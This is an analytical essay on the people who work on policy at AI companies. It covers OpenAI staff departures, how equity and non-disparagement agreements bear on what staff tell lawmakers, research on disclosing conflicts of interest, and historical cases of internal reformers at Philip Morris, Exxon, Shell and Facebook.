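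Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. His work there covers measures of AI ability and the prospect of AI speeding up its own development, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. In the summer of 2026, METR published his survey of ways to compare AI agents and his study with Nate Rush of whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These subjects are not closely related to the job losses that OpenAI was supposedly reluctant to discuss. His move shows that he could find useful work outside OpenAI, but not what OpenAI would have stopped him from publishing.

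It is harder to say what OpenAI lost. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, but most of the departures he had in mind were of technical researchers. Obsolete looked at four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors who had worked at OpenAI were still there. Some people may be counted more than once, and heavy turnover over five years is normal at a fast-growing company, but OpenAI still lost most of the people who remembered why it had adopted its early policies.

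OpenAI also lost an internal opponent of treating AI as a race between democracies and autocracies. Brundage warned in his post that this framing makes companies more likely to cut corners on safety, and he would probably have objected to the talk of American "global dominance" in OpenAI's March 2025 proposals to the White House. But as Obsolete points out, Altman was already arguing that democracies must prevail over China before Brundage resigned, so an objection might not have achieved much.

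### What resignations reveal about the people who stayed

These departures are good evidence that several capable people were unhappy with OpenAI. Safety-motivated staff may still have had influence there, because people who lose internal arguments are more likely to leave than people who win them.

Finding out how often policy staff win internal disputes requires asking both those who left and those who stayed. Suppose that 100 policy employees each have one internal dispute, which 40 win and 60 lose, and that 4 of the winners and 30 of the losers leave over the next year. A journalist who interviews only the 34 leavers will find that 30 of them (88%) lost, when the true share is 60%. A visitor who talks only to the 66 who stayed will find that 36 of them (55%) won, when the true share is 40%.

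The researchers who left didn't claim that they had been powerless. Brundage listed practices his teams had started. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had "probably made a positive difference", though he regretted not leaving sooner. Krueger wrote in an exit note that many colleagues were still working on policy and ethics, including on OpenAI's framework for handling dangerous capabilities, as Goldman reports.

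Staying proves just as little, because some people who stay are winning arguments while others need the salary, like their colleagues or have stopped trying. Kokotajlo thought incentives also affected what people considered reasonable, so that staff at each company concluded it would be good for humanity if their company won the race to AGI. If he is right, some who stayed were content because their views had changed.

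Comparing OpenAI's conduct before and after the departures is also inconclusive. The company opposed SB 1047 while three of the five still worked there, and it moved towards regulation in 2026, after all of them had left. Anyone who thinks their presence made OpenAI more willing to accept regulation has to explain that order of events. The summer's security incidents and pressure from other employees are plausible explanations, and OpenAI might have moved sooner if the five had stayed. But the company's most important concessions did not depend on these five people working there.

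## Do equity and contracts compromise what staff tell policymakers?

Staff who resign from an AI company usually give up shares they would have received by staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. Equity gives staff a personal financial interest in the bills they discuss with legislators, but for most of them this interest is much smaller than what they would lose by leaving.

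### How staff come to own part of the company

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, an ownership stake in the company. A new employee receives a grant when she joins and often gets more later. The grant vests, or becomes hers, in stages, typically over about four years. If she leaves early, she keeps the vested part and loses the rest.

Equity can take the form of stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic has issued employees 1.77 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, along with more than a billion restricted stock units. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November, so an average option was then worth about $80. OpenAI has used "profit units", which Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps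 Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes as essentially rights to the company's future profits.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell. In February 2026, when it was still private, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale its board had not approved was void. Staff at private companies mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy their shares or buys the shares itself. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part. Until then, an employee can own valuable shares but have little cash, especially if she owes tax on shares she can't sell.

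### What a bill would cost her

Suppose a policy staffer holds $2 million in vested shares and $3 million in unvested shares. A bill that cut the company's value by 2% would cost her

0.02 × $5 million = $100,000.

Resigning would cost her the unvested $3 million, which is 30 times as much.

The gap is even wider for any one decision, because she has little control over whether the bill passes. If she raised its chance of passing by 0.8 percentage points, like the staffer in the replaceability example, it would cost her $800 in expectation. If she criticised the company publicly at a 1% risk of dismissal, it would cost her $30,000 in expectation. If she thought only about her shares, she would hardly care which side she took on most bills, but she would be very careful not to get fired.

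She would also have a reason to keep delaying her resignation. If the $3 million vests evenly over three years, each extra month is worth about $83,000, and a new grant starts another vesting period. Some people leave anyway, as Jacob Coxon did when he quit Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested.

But a law that halved the company's value would cost her $2.5 million, nearly as much as resigning. Officials should therefore be most careful about her advice on the strictest proposals, which could threaten the whole business. Her shares may not always bias her against regulation, though, since a law that burdens competitors more than her own company could make her richer.

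### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, according to the first Vox report on it (17 May 2024, quoted in Willison 2024). The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

A few days later, Vox published a separation letter, quoted by the blogger Hasnain, that gave departing employees 60 days to sign "in order to retain such Units". According to Business Insider, a California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

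In the invented example, the threat changes only the cost of criticising the company after leaving.

| What the staffer does | Cost if the company can take vested shares | Cost if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, and the bill passes | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Resigns and keeps quiet | $3 million | $3 million |
| Resigns and criticises the company | $5 million | $3 million |

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the fullest account of what followed. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. He said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future, but wasn't yet sure what he would say. He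 was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the first Vox report. The next day Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

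The documents make both explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline, and Altman had signed company documents from April 2023 that contained the equity terms. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the terms, since executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, but someone at OpenAI wrote the letters and sent them to departing staff for years.

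OpenAI then told current and former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. So Kokotajlo apparently kept the equity he had expected to lose.

OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's shares is a weak defence, because the threat of losing them was enough to get people to sign. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. By one estimate on LessWrong, more than 500 people may have signed, and only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

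OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements affected officials as well as staff. A congressional aide who phoned ten former OpenAI employees in 2023 and heard no criticism might have concluded that they had no serious concerns, when some may have had concerns but been unable to say so or explain why. If Kokotajlo had signed and OpenAI had kept its policy, his August 2024 letter attacking the company's lobbying on SB 1047 could have cost him his vested equity.

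In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements illegally prevented staff from warning regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month. The Commission has not announced any action. AIWI also cites Lawfare, a legal publication, which argued that OpenAI's promises did not change the law, so another AI company could still write a similar contract. Newer whistleblower laws limit such contracts for some kinds of disclosure.

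A company can also pressure former staff by excluding them from tender offers, without cancelling their shares. In May 2024, critics asked OpenAI to promise in writing that everyone could join future sales. Former employees could sell in OpenAI's most recent buyback, but while OpenAI remains private, they depend on it for most chances to sell.

### The dispute over Anthropic's severance agreements

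Anthropic had used secret non-disparagement clauses too. In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he knew of agreements at Anthropic similar to OpenAI's. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had been removing such terms since 1 June. He said anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce it against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

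McCandlish wrote that some of the old agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a "straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen plainly banned it. Neel Nanda said that his agreement with Anthropic very explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms, and that Anthropic had since released him. McCandlish may have had other agreements in mind, but his description was wrong about Nanda's. According to an unconfirmed claim, Anthropic refused one employee's request to remove the clause.

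Anthropic put its clauses in severance agreements, which normally offer a departing employee something extra for signing, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away what people had already earned. Turning down an extra payment is easier than losing most of your family's savings, but officials wouldn't know under either arrangement that someone had agreed to keep quiet.

Anthropic now has the better formal policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave it full marks in January 2026 for stating that its agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored zero.

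But these assurances may not help a former policy employee much. Suppose she wants to tell a legislator that the company privately asked for a weaker bill than it supported in public. It's unclear whether that counts as a safety concern, and confidentiality rules may still cover what she knows. A company that wanted to reassure officials could promise in writing that former staff are free to discuss its lobbying.

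### Larger stakes, and more chances to sell

The sums are much larger now than when Kokotajlo left OpenAI. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. The average is about $44 million each, although early employees have far more than recent recruits and some of the equity hasn't vested.

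An employee would find it hard to notice what a typical safety bill had done to her wealth, because ordinary market movements are much larger. If a bill lowered the share price by 2%, an employee with the average holding would lose $880,000. But according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the following day at $88.30, a fall of more than a fifth.

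Executives have much more at stake than their policy staff. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held $19 billion to $20 billion in shares at the listing price, so the same 2% fall would cost each of them around $400 million. After the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*. He may mean it, but nobody can test the promise until keeping it would be expensive. Even a policy employee with no shares would present positions chosen by people with billions of dollars at stake.

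Staff can sell their shares more easily once their company is publicly traded. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule sales at least 30 days ahead, and often 60. Policy staff may learn of a coming law or a change in the company's position before investors do. Scheduling sales stops them from trading on this information, but they still benefit if the share price rises.

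OpenAI employees have had fewer chances to sell. The Chinese financial news report *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (金融界, 2026) says OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Staff had sold $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation, and $1.5 billion in 2024. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or earlier.

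More money could make some staff freer to speak. Someone who has sold $4 million of shares can afford to lose her job, unlike someone whose family savings are nearly all in shares she can't sell. But an employee with $4 million in the bank may have another $20 million still to vest, which gives her a reason to stay. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* asked on the company's first day of trading what the new wealth would mean for it. The listing will probably do most to free long-serving staff whose shares have nearly all vested, and executives are also most likely to listen to them.

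### What medicine suggests about money and advice

Brundage wrote that people are "right to question" industry's policy ideas because of financial conflicts, and added that his own analysis had surely shown "some bias". He attributed the bias partly to his closeness to his colleagues, so paying him entirely in cash might not have removed it.

The calculation about the $5 million stake assumes that people weigh the money deliberately. Research in medicine suggests that money can influence people even when they don't. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) found that doctors who accepted a single meal from a drug company, worth less than $20 on average, prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who accepted none. Companies may have invited doctors who already liked the drug, so the meals may not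 have caused all of the difference. But any influence the meals did have was probably unconscious, because hardly any doctor would deliberately change a prescription for a $20 meal.

People are also bad at noticing their own bias. In *Of Principles and Pens* (2001), a survey of trainee doctors by Steinman and colleagues, 61% said drug company promotions did not affect their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. A policy employee who is certain her shares don't influence her may be making the same mistake.

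Research findings also vary with funding. The review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers were about 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Sponsors can get such results without anyone falsifying data, by choosing which treatments to compare. If a company chooses which costs and benefits of a bill its staff study, that choice could slant its policy research in the same way.

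The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient expects her doctor to be on her side, while a legislator has more reason to be wary of a company's employee.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this remedy in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

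Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. The volunteers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and felt entitled to do so because they had given a warning.

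The volunteers in the experiment were strangers who dealt with each other briefly and had no reputation to protect. A policy employee meets the same congressional aides for years, so she has more reason to be careful. But an aide could still make the volunteers' mistake, since he can know that she owns shares without knowing how far to discount what she says.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person being advised. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. This suggests a committee should collect financial information in writing before a meeting and let members decide after the employee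 has left.

Disclosure can discourage people from taking on a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict often turned it down if they would have to disclose it. A company could apply this by letting new policy staff choose cash instead of shares and publishing how many do.

### What Congress requires, and the dispute over Horizon fellows

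Witnesses who testify to the House of Representatives and don't represent a government must list any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that they received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing. They must also say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director or officer, of any organisation with an interest in the subject. They don't have to disclose shares, so an Anthropic employee could testify about an AI bill without saying how much of the company's stock she holds.

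The Senate has no equivalent chamber-wide rule, and its committees set their own. Neither chamber's witness rules apply to private briefings, where policy staff do much of their work. Anthropic's directors and top executives must now report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but ordinary policy staff don't have to.

The dispute over Horizon fellows was about advisers who work inside Congress. A 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, described AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service paid their salaries with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. One fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing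 licences for advanced AI.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight went further, saying that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funders had policy interests, or help draft laws that might benefit those funders.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme didn't pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or choose which offices they joined. That is in some tension with a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

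Zwetsloot's best argument was that congressional offices need technical experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. If an office's only AI expert couldn't work on AI bills, its staff would depend more on what companies told them. Disclosure seems better than Stretton's ban, particularly if it includes shares in a fellow's former employer. A fellow who still owned such shares would have a more direct conflict of interest than one paid by a foundation with strong opinions.

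### Recusal, sale and pledges

Recusal means staying out of decisions in which you have a personal interest. Federal law requires it of executive branch officials whose shareholdings exceed a small limit. A company's policy employee can't follow the same rule, because working on bills that affect the company is her job. She could recuse herself from narrower decisions, such as whether the company should publish research that might hurt its share price.

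Selling vested shares removes only part of a staffer's financial conflict. If the staffer in the example sells her $2 million of vested shares, the 2% fall costs her $60,000 instead of $100,000, and resigning still costs her $3 million. Paying her in cash on the same vesting schedule would remove her financial interest in the bill, but she would still lose $3 million by resigning. To reduce both conflicts, the company would have to pay her as she works and defer nothing. Companies defer pay to keep people from leaving, so this would make it harder for them to retain staff.

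Some staff may not want to sell their shares anyway. Anthropic's employee share sale earlier in 2026 was smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because some employees expected a better price after the listing, according to 金融界.

Some staff promise to give away some of their shares. Mint reports that Anthropic employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and that the company adds three times as much. Those who joined later can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one to one.

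A pledge makes an employee less likely to be acting out of greed, but it may not make her more impartial. Suppose the staffer pledges $1 million of her vested shares under the more generous scheme. If the company also contributes shares, her charities receive $4 million in shares and she keeps $4 million. A 2% fall in the share price would then cost her $80,000 and her charities another $80,000 if they haven't sold. If she cares as much about the charities' money as her own, her interest in defeating the bill rises from $100,000 to $160,000. She might even feel more justified in protecting the share price, since much of the money would go to good causes.

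Disclosure is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can be combined with any of these remedies. An official should learn roughly how much equity an adviser holds, how much has yet to vest, and whether any agreement limits what she can say. Any such agreement is often the most important of the three when the adviser has left the company. It also helps to know where former critics work now. William Saunders, who wrote the SB 1047 letter with Kokotajlo, has since joined Anthropic, so he may have a financial interest in a competitor of the company he criticised.

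### Outside advocates have funders too

Company staff can fairly object that advocates at nonprofits also depend on their funders. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million for its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. An advocate who decided AI was less dangerous than she had thought might lose her grant and her job.

Still, the advocate usually wouldn't lose millions of dollars by changing her mind, and her funder usually earns nothing whether a bill passes or fails. Officials can also compare advocates with different funders, as long as the groups don't have hidden financial links like those Bertrand and colleagues studied.

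Anthropic's wealth could create many such links. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go to his philanthropy, so the money available for grants may rise and fall with the company's value. Anthropic's employees may soon donate billions of dollars in pledged shares. Many of them worry about AI risk, and some will probably support nonprofits that criticise AI companies and propose laws to restrain them. A nonprofit that hopes for these gifts has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to. An aide who asks a nonprofit for a second opinion on a bill that Anthropic opposes should also ask how much of its money comes from Anthropic shareholders.

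## What happened to internal reformers in tobacco, oil and social media companies?

Lawsuits and leaks have exposed many internal papers from tobacco, oil and social media companies, which show some of what staff told management and what management did next. AI policy teams have left no comparable record yet. The older cases can be compared by what job each person had, what they knew, what they asked for, how the company responded, and what eventually changed the company's conduct or the law. Most of these people were scientists or product staff, and only Sarah Wynn-Williams, at Facebook, worked in a policy department.

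### Victor DeNoble's nicotine research at Philip Morris

The cigarette maker Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to set up an animal laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a nicotine substitute with the same rewarding effect on the brain but less harm to the heart. DeNoble later described the work under oath in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, for the US government's lawsuit against the tobacco companies. He said he took the job because he thought a tobacco company was asking him to make its product safer. That motive makes him more similar to safety-motivated staff at AI companies than most whistleblowers are.

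DeNoble's best-known experiment gave rats two levers. One did nothing, and the other sent nicotine into the rat's vein. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more. DeNoble then gave some of them a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and they stopped. Rats given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects only outside the brain kept pressing. This showed that they were pressing the lever for nicotine's effect on their brains.

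The result did not prove that nicotine is addictive. DeNoble testified that self-administration is one sign that people may abuse a drug, and that rats worked less hard for nicotine than for cocaine. But he added that alcohol is also only weakly rewarding to rats, so a weak effect in rats is little evidence that people won't abuse a drug.

DeNoble asked for permission to publish. In late 1982 he presented the laboratory's work at the company's New York headquarters. He remembered only one question, from Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, who asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Management nevertheless approved the paper in January 1983, and the journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted it. Around the same time, company lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its records. In July, two months before the paper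 was due to appear, managers told DeNoble to withdraw it, and in August they promoted him.

Philip Morris closed the laboratory in April 1984. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the company kept DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele on the payroll while they looked for other jobs, but threatened legal action if they published. When DeNoble returned a few days later, the animals, cages and data were gone.

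Managers had also asked DeNoble to review public health bodies' statements that smoking was addictive, and to write as if he were an academic who knew nothing about the company's own research. They wanted to have a public reply ready that used none of the laboratory's findings. DeNoble was therefore helping to prepare the company's defence while it kept his most relevant evidence secret. A policy employee at an AI company could be in the same position if she had to criticise a bill using only public information while knowing of internal test results that supported the bill.

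DeNoble said nothing publicly for ten years. When investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted him in early 1994, he told them he was bound by a secrecy agreement. He testified to Congress that April. The Los Angeles Times reported that Philip Morris denied both that its research had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results. The denial about addiction is defensible if it refers only to the rat study, for the reasons DeNoble himself gave. The denial of suppression is very hard to believe, because the company made him withdraw a paper that a journal had already accepted.

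### Jeffrey Wigand and the lawsuits

Jeffrey Wigand had a much more senior job, as vice-president for research and development at Brown & Williamson, another cigarette maker. He worked on less harmful cigarettes until the company dismissed him in 1993. He said he had asked executives to remove coumarin, a flavouring that had caused tumours in animals, from a pipe tobacco, and that they refused because doing so would hurt sales. In 1996 he said on national television that the company manipulated its tobacco to strengthen nicotine's effect.

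Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for breaking his confidentiality agreement and compiled a dossier attacking his character. The broadcaster CBS had never signed the agreement, but it had held back his interview for months because it feared being sued over it too.

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, leaked documents showing that tobacco companies had lied to the public. He had no senior post and no chance of persuading executives, but the documents probably mattered as much as Wigand's testimony, because a company can attack a witness's character more easily than it can discredit its own memos.

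Tobacco companies changed their public position on addiction when they started to lose in court. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's papers, they had resisted for so long because a smoker who sues has a better case if she was addicted. The industry's lobbying group had warned internally that it could not defend smoking as a free choice if smokers were addicts. Legal defeats and falling public support, according to the study, led Philip Morris to concede in October 1997 that cigarettes were addictive "under some definitions". A year later, the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years.

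DeNoble and Wigand contributed to this outcome by giving evidence to people outside their companies. Neither had managed to change his employer's position while he worked there.

### Why Philip Morris asked for regulation

Around 2000, Philip Morris began to support FDA regulation of tobacco after fighting it for years. From its public statements alone, an observer might have concluded that reformers had won an argument inside the company.

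McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched the documents that tobacco companies had to release under their settlement with the states. They concluded that Philip Morris supported regulation as part of an effort to repair its poor image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company hoped that regulation would make it look like a responsible maker of a risky product, and that this would also help it in court.

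Philip Morris had started planning well before it changed its public position. In 1999, while it was still fighting the FDA's authority in court, an internal presentation called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled questions, such as how to measure whether a product was less harmful, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. Under another plan, Project Sunrise, the company set out to weaken the tobacco control movement by exploiting disagreements within it and working with some of its members. This is close to using staff for cover, except that the company hoped to gain credibility from its opponents rather than its own employees.

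Philip Morris also had evidence that regulation might reassure smokers. Its market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF (2005), where McDaniel and Malone worked. Malone said this was a reason for caution about any bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company".

The search method may exaggerate how calculating the company was. McDaniel and Malone started with terms such as "regulatory strategy", which would find strategic arguments more easily than moral ones. An executive who thought the company had behaved disgracefully might have said so in private, then written a memo about the share price to persuade the board. The reference to employee morale also suggests that staff had some indirect influence, since management seems to have worried about how working for a hated company affected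 them. But nobody has produced a document showing that internal reformers caused the change, and the commercial reasons were enough to cause it without them.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, 26 years after DeNoble withdrew his paper. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a critique published soon afterwards, objected that the law stopped states from setting their own product standards and required the FDA to consider whether a rule was technically achievable or might create a black market. These conditions gave companies many grounds for challenging rules in court. Rival manufacturers called the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act because they expected it to protect Philip Morris's leading brand.

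But the Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no power over tobacco without a new law, and several large health groups thought this one was worth having. A law can reduce harm even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. When an AI company endorses a federal bill, its motives therefore matter less than the bill's text, particularly any clause that overrides stricter state rules.

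### Exxon's climate scientists

Scientists at the oil company Exxon had the attention of senior management, which many policy staff want. In July 1977 one of them, James Black, briefed Exxon's management committee on the greenhouse effect. In 1982 the company's research arm prepared a longer briefing, which circulated widely among managers but was for authorised company use only.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how good the scientists' information was by comparing their projections of global temperature with the warming that followed. They collected every available projection that scientists at Exxon, or at ExxonMobil after its merger in 1999, had reported between 1977 and 2003. Of these 16 projections, 12 came from models that company scientists had built or run.

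On average, the company's projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average in 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Ten of the company's 16 projections were statistically consistent with observed temperatures. Combining projections from the same graph or table raises the share to 10 of 12, so Supran and colleagues give a range of 63% to 83%. They also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's models averaged 72%, compared with 69% for the independent ones.

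Exxon's earliest projection of warming, from 1977, was too high, so an executive who doubted it then would have been partly right. Executives had much less excuse for doubt by the mid-1980s.

The company's public statements contradicted its internal research. A 1988 internal memo proposed that Exxon emphasise the uncertainty of the science. In 2015 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon had projected in 1982 that the higher concentration would cause about 1.3°C more warming.

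Supran and colleagues are not neutral about ExxonMobil. Two of them have given expert input to climate lawsuits and supported campaigns for investors to sell fossil fuel shares, and the team received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. ExxonMobil disputes that it misled the public. However, the study sets out its methods and data sources, so a critic could repeat the calculations, and the contrast with Tillerson's remark doesn't depend on the choice of statistical test.

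Exxon's scientists warned management that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, but there is little sign that they asked the company to support a particular law, so they were advisers more than reformers. Their experience still casts serious doubt on the idea that accurate facts will change a company's lobbying. Exxon's executives had good forecasts, and a forecast that the company's main product would cause dangerous warming may have made them more determined to resist regulation.

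Unlike DeNoble, Exxon's scientists could publish. Five of the 12 documents containing the projections were peer-reviewed papers, and ExxonMobil has since pointed to its scientists' publications when accused of hiding what it knew. So honest research can help the world and give the company something to cite in its defence. Letting researchers publish is not enough if the company's lobbyists contradict their findings.

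Outsiders have applied most of the later pressure, through lawsuits, hearings and a 2021 shareholder revolt that replaced three ExxonMobil directors. In early 2023, after the revolt, InfluenceMap, which tracks corporate lobbying on climate, still judged that ExxonMobil was lobbying against the goals of the Paris Agreement.

### The people who left Shell

In 2020 Shell promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. By December several leaders of its clean energy work had left, including Marc van Gerven, who ran its solar, storage and onshore wind businesses, and Katherine Dixon, a leader in its energy transition strategy team. Some executives had pushed for a faster move away from oil, but top management preferred to stay closer to its current path, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Axios' *The rocky path into a lower carbon world* (2020).

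Unlike DeNoble, these people had budgets and senior titles. They also agreed with the company's official goal and disagreed with management mainly about speed. That can be a weak position, because management can reply that it is already doing what they want. Shell gave roughly this answer when it said it was strengthening its team for the net-zero push, as reported in Upstream's *'Mindset not there'*.

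The departures are only modest evidence of a defeat. Offshore Energy noted that not every exit was known to be linked to frustration with the pace of change, and executives who understand wind and solar power had many other places to work. Shell's later decisions are stronger evidence. In 2024 it weakened its 2030 target for cutting the carbon intensity of its energy and dropped its 2035 target. If the executives who left had been good at resisting such decisions, Shell no longer had them when it made these.

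Caroline Dennett broke with Shell much more publicly in May 2022. She was an outside consultant who had surveyed Shell's workers about safety for 11 years to help prevent accidents such as explosions and spills. In a video and an email to more than a thousand staff, she accused Shell of ignoring the risks of climate change while planning to extract more oil and gas, and urged its executives to ask themselves whether they believed their own plans. Shell replied that it was determined to reach net zero by 2050.

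Dennett complained partly that Shell took one kind of safety seriously but not another. Its staff could sincerely work to eliminate accidents while the company expanded the business she thought did the most damage. AI companies could similarly test each product carefully but take less care in deciding how fast to build more powerful ones. An employee who spends her time on product tests may accurately see a great deal of concern for safety in that part of the company's work.

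There is no clear sign that Dennett's resignation changed Shell's plans. As a contractor, she had no vote on them and no colleagues ready to leave with her.

### Facebook's Civic Integrity team

Facebook's Civic Integrity team is the best example here of insiders who influenced their company. Its roughly 300 people worked on elections in the United States and on political misuse of the site abroad. Their leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, often reminded them of their oath, which included commitments to keep people safe and defuse angry polarisation. According to TIME, both former employees and Facebook have said the team fixed some of the platform's problems.

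The team worked on something management also wanted. After the scandal over Russian interference in the 2016 election, executives badly needed the 2020 election to go smoothly. Facebook adopted dozens of temporary measures to limit hateful and deceptive posts but rolled many of them back after the election, Nieman Lab reports.

In early December 2020, a month after the vote, Facebook broke up the team. Heath, a reporter at The Information, saw internal memos that moved its members into a larger organisation under Guy Rosen, a vice-president. Facebook said this would share their experience across the company, but former employees said management had grown tired of the team's criticism. VICE suggests that the election had passed without a major incident and executives thought the job was done. All three explanations could be partly true.

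On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. According to Fortune (2021), an internal Facebook analysis later found that groups disputing the election result had been spreading misinformation and "violent hate". It also found that the company had looked at individual violations and missed the harm done by the wider network. The team's closure doesn't fully explain this failure, since some election measures stayed in place until after the inauguration and its former members still worked at Facebook. But specialists who had just changed jobs were probably less able to notice a new kind of threat.

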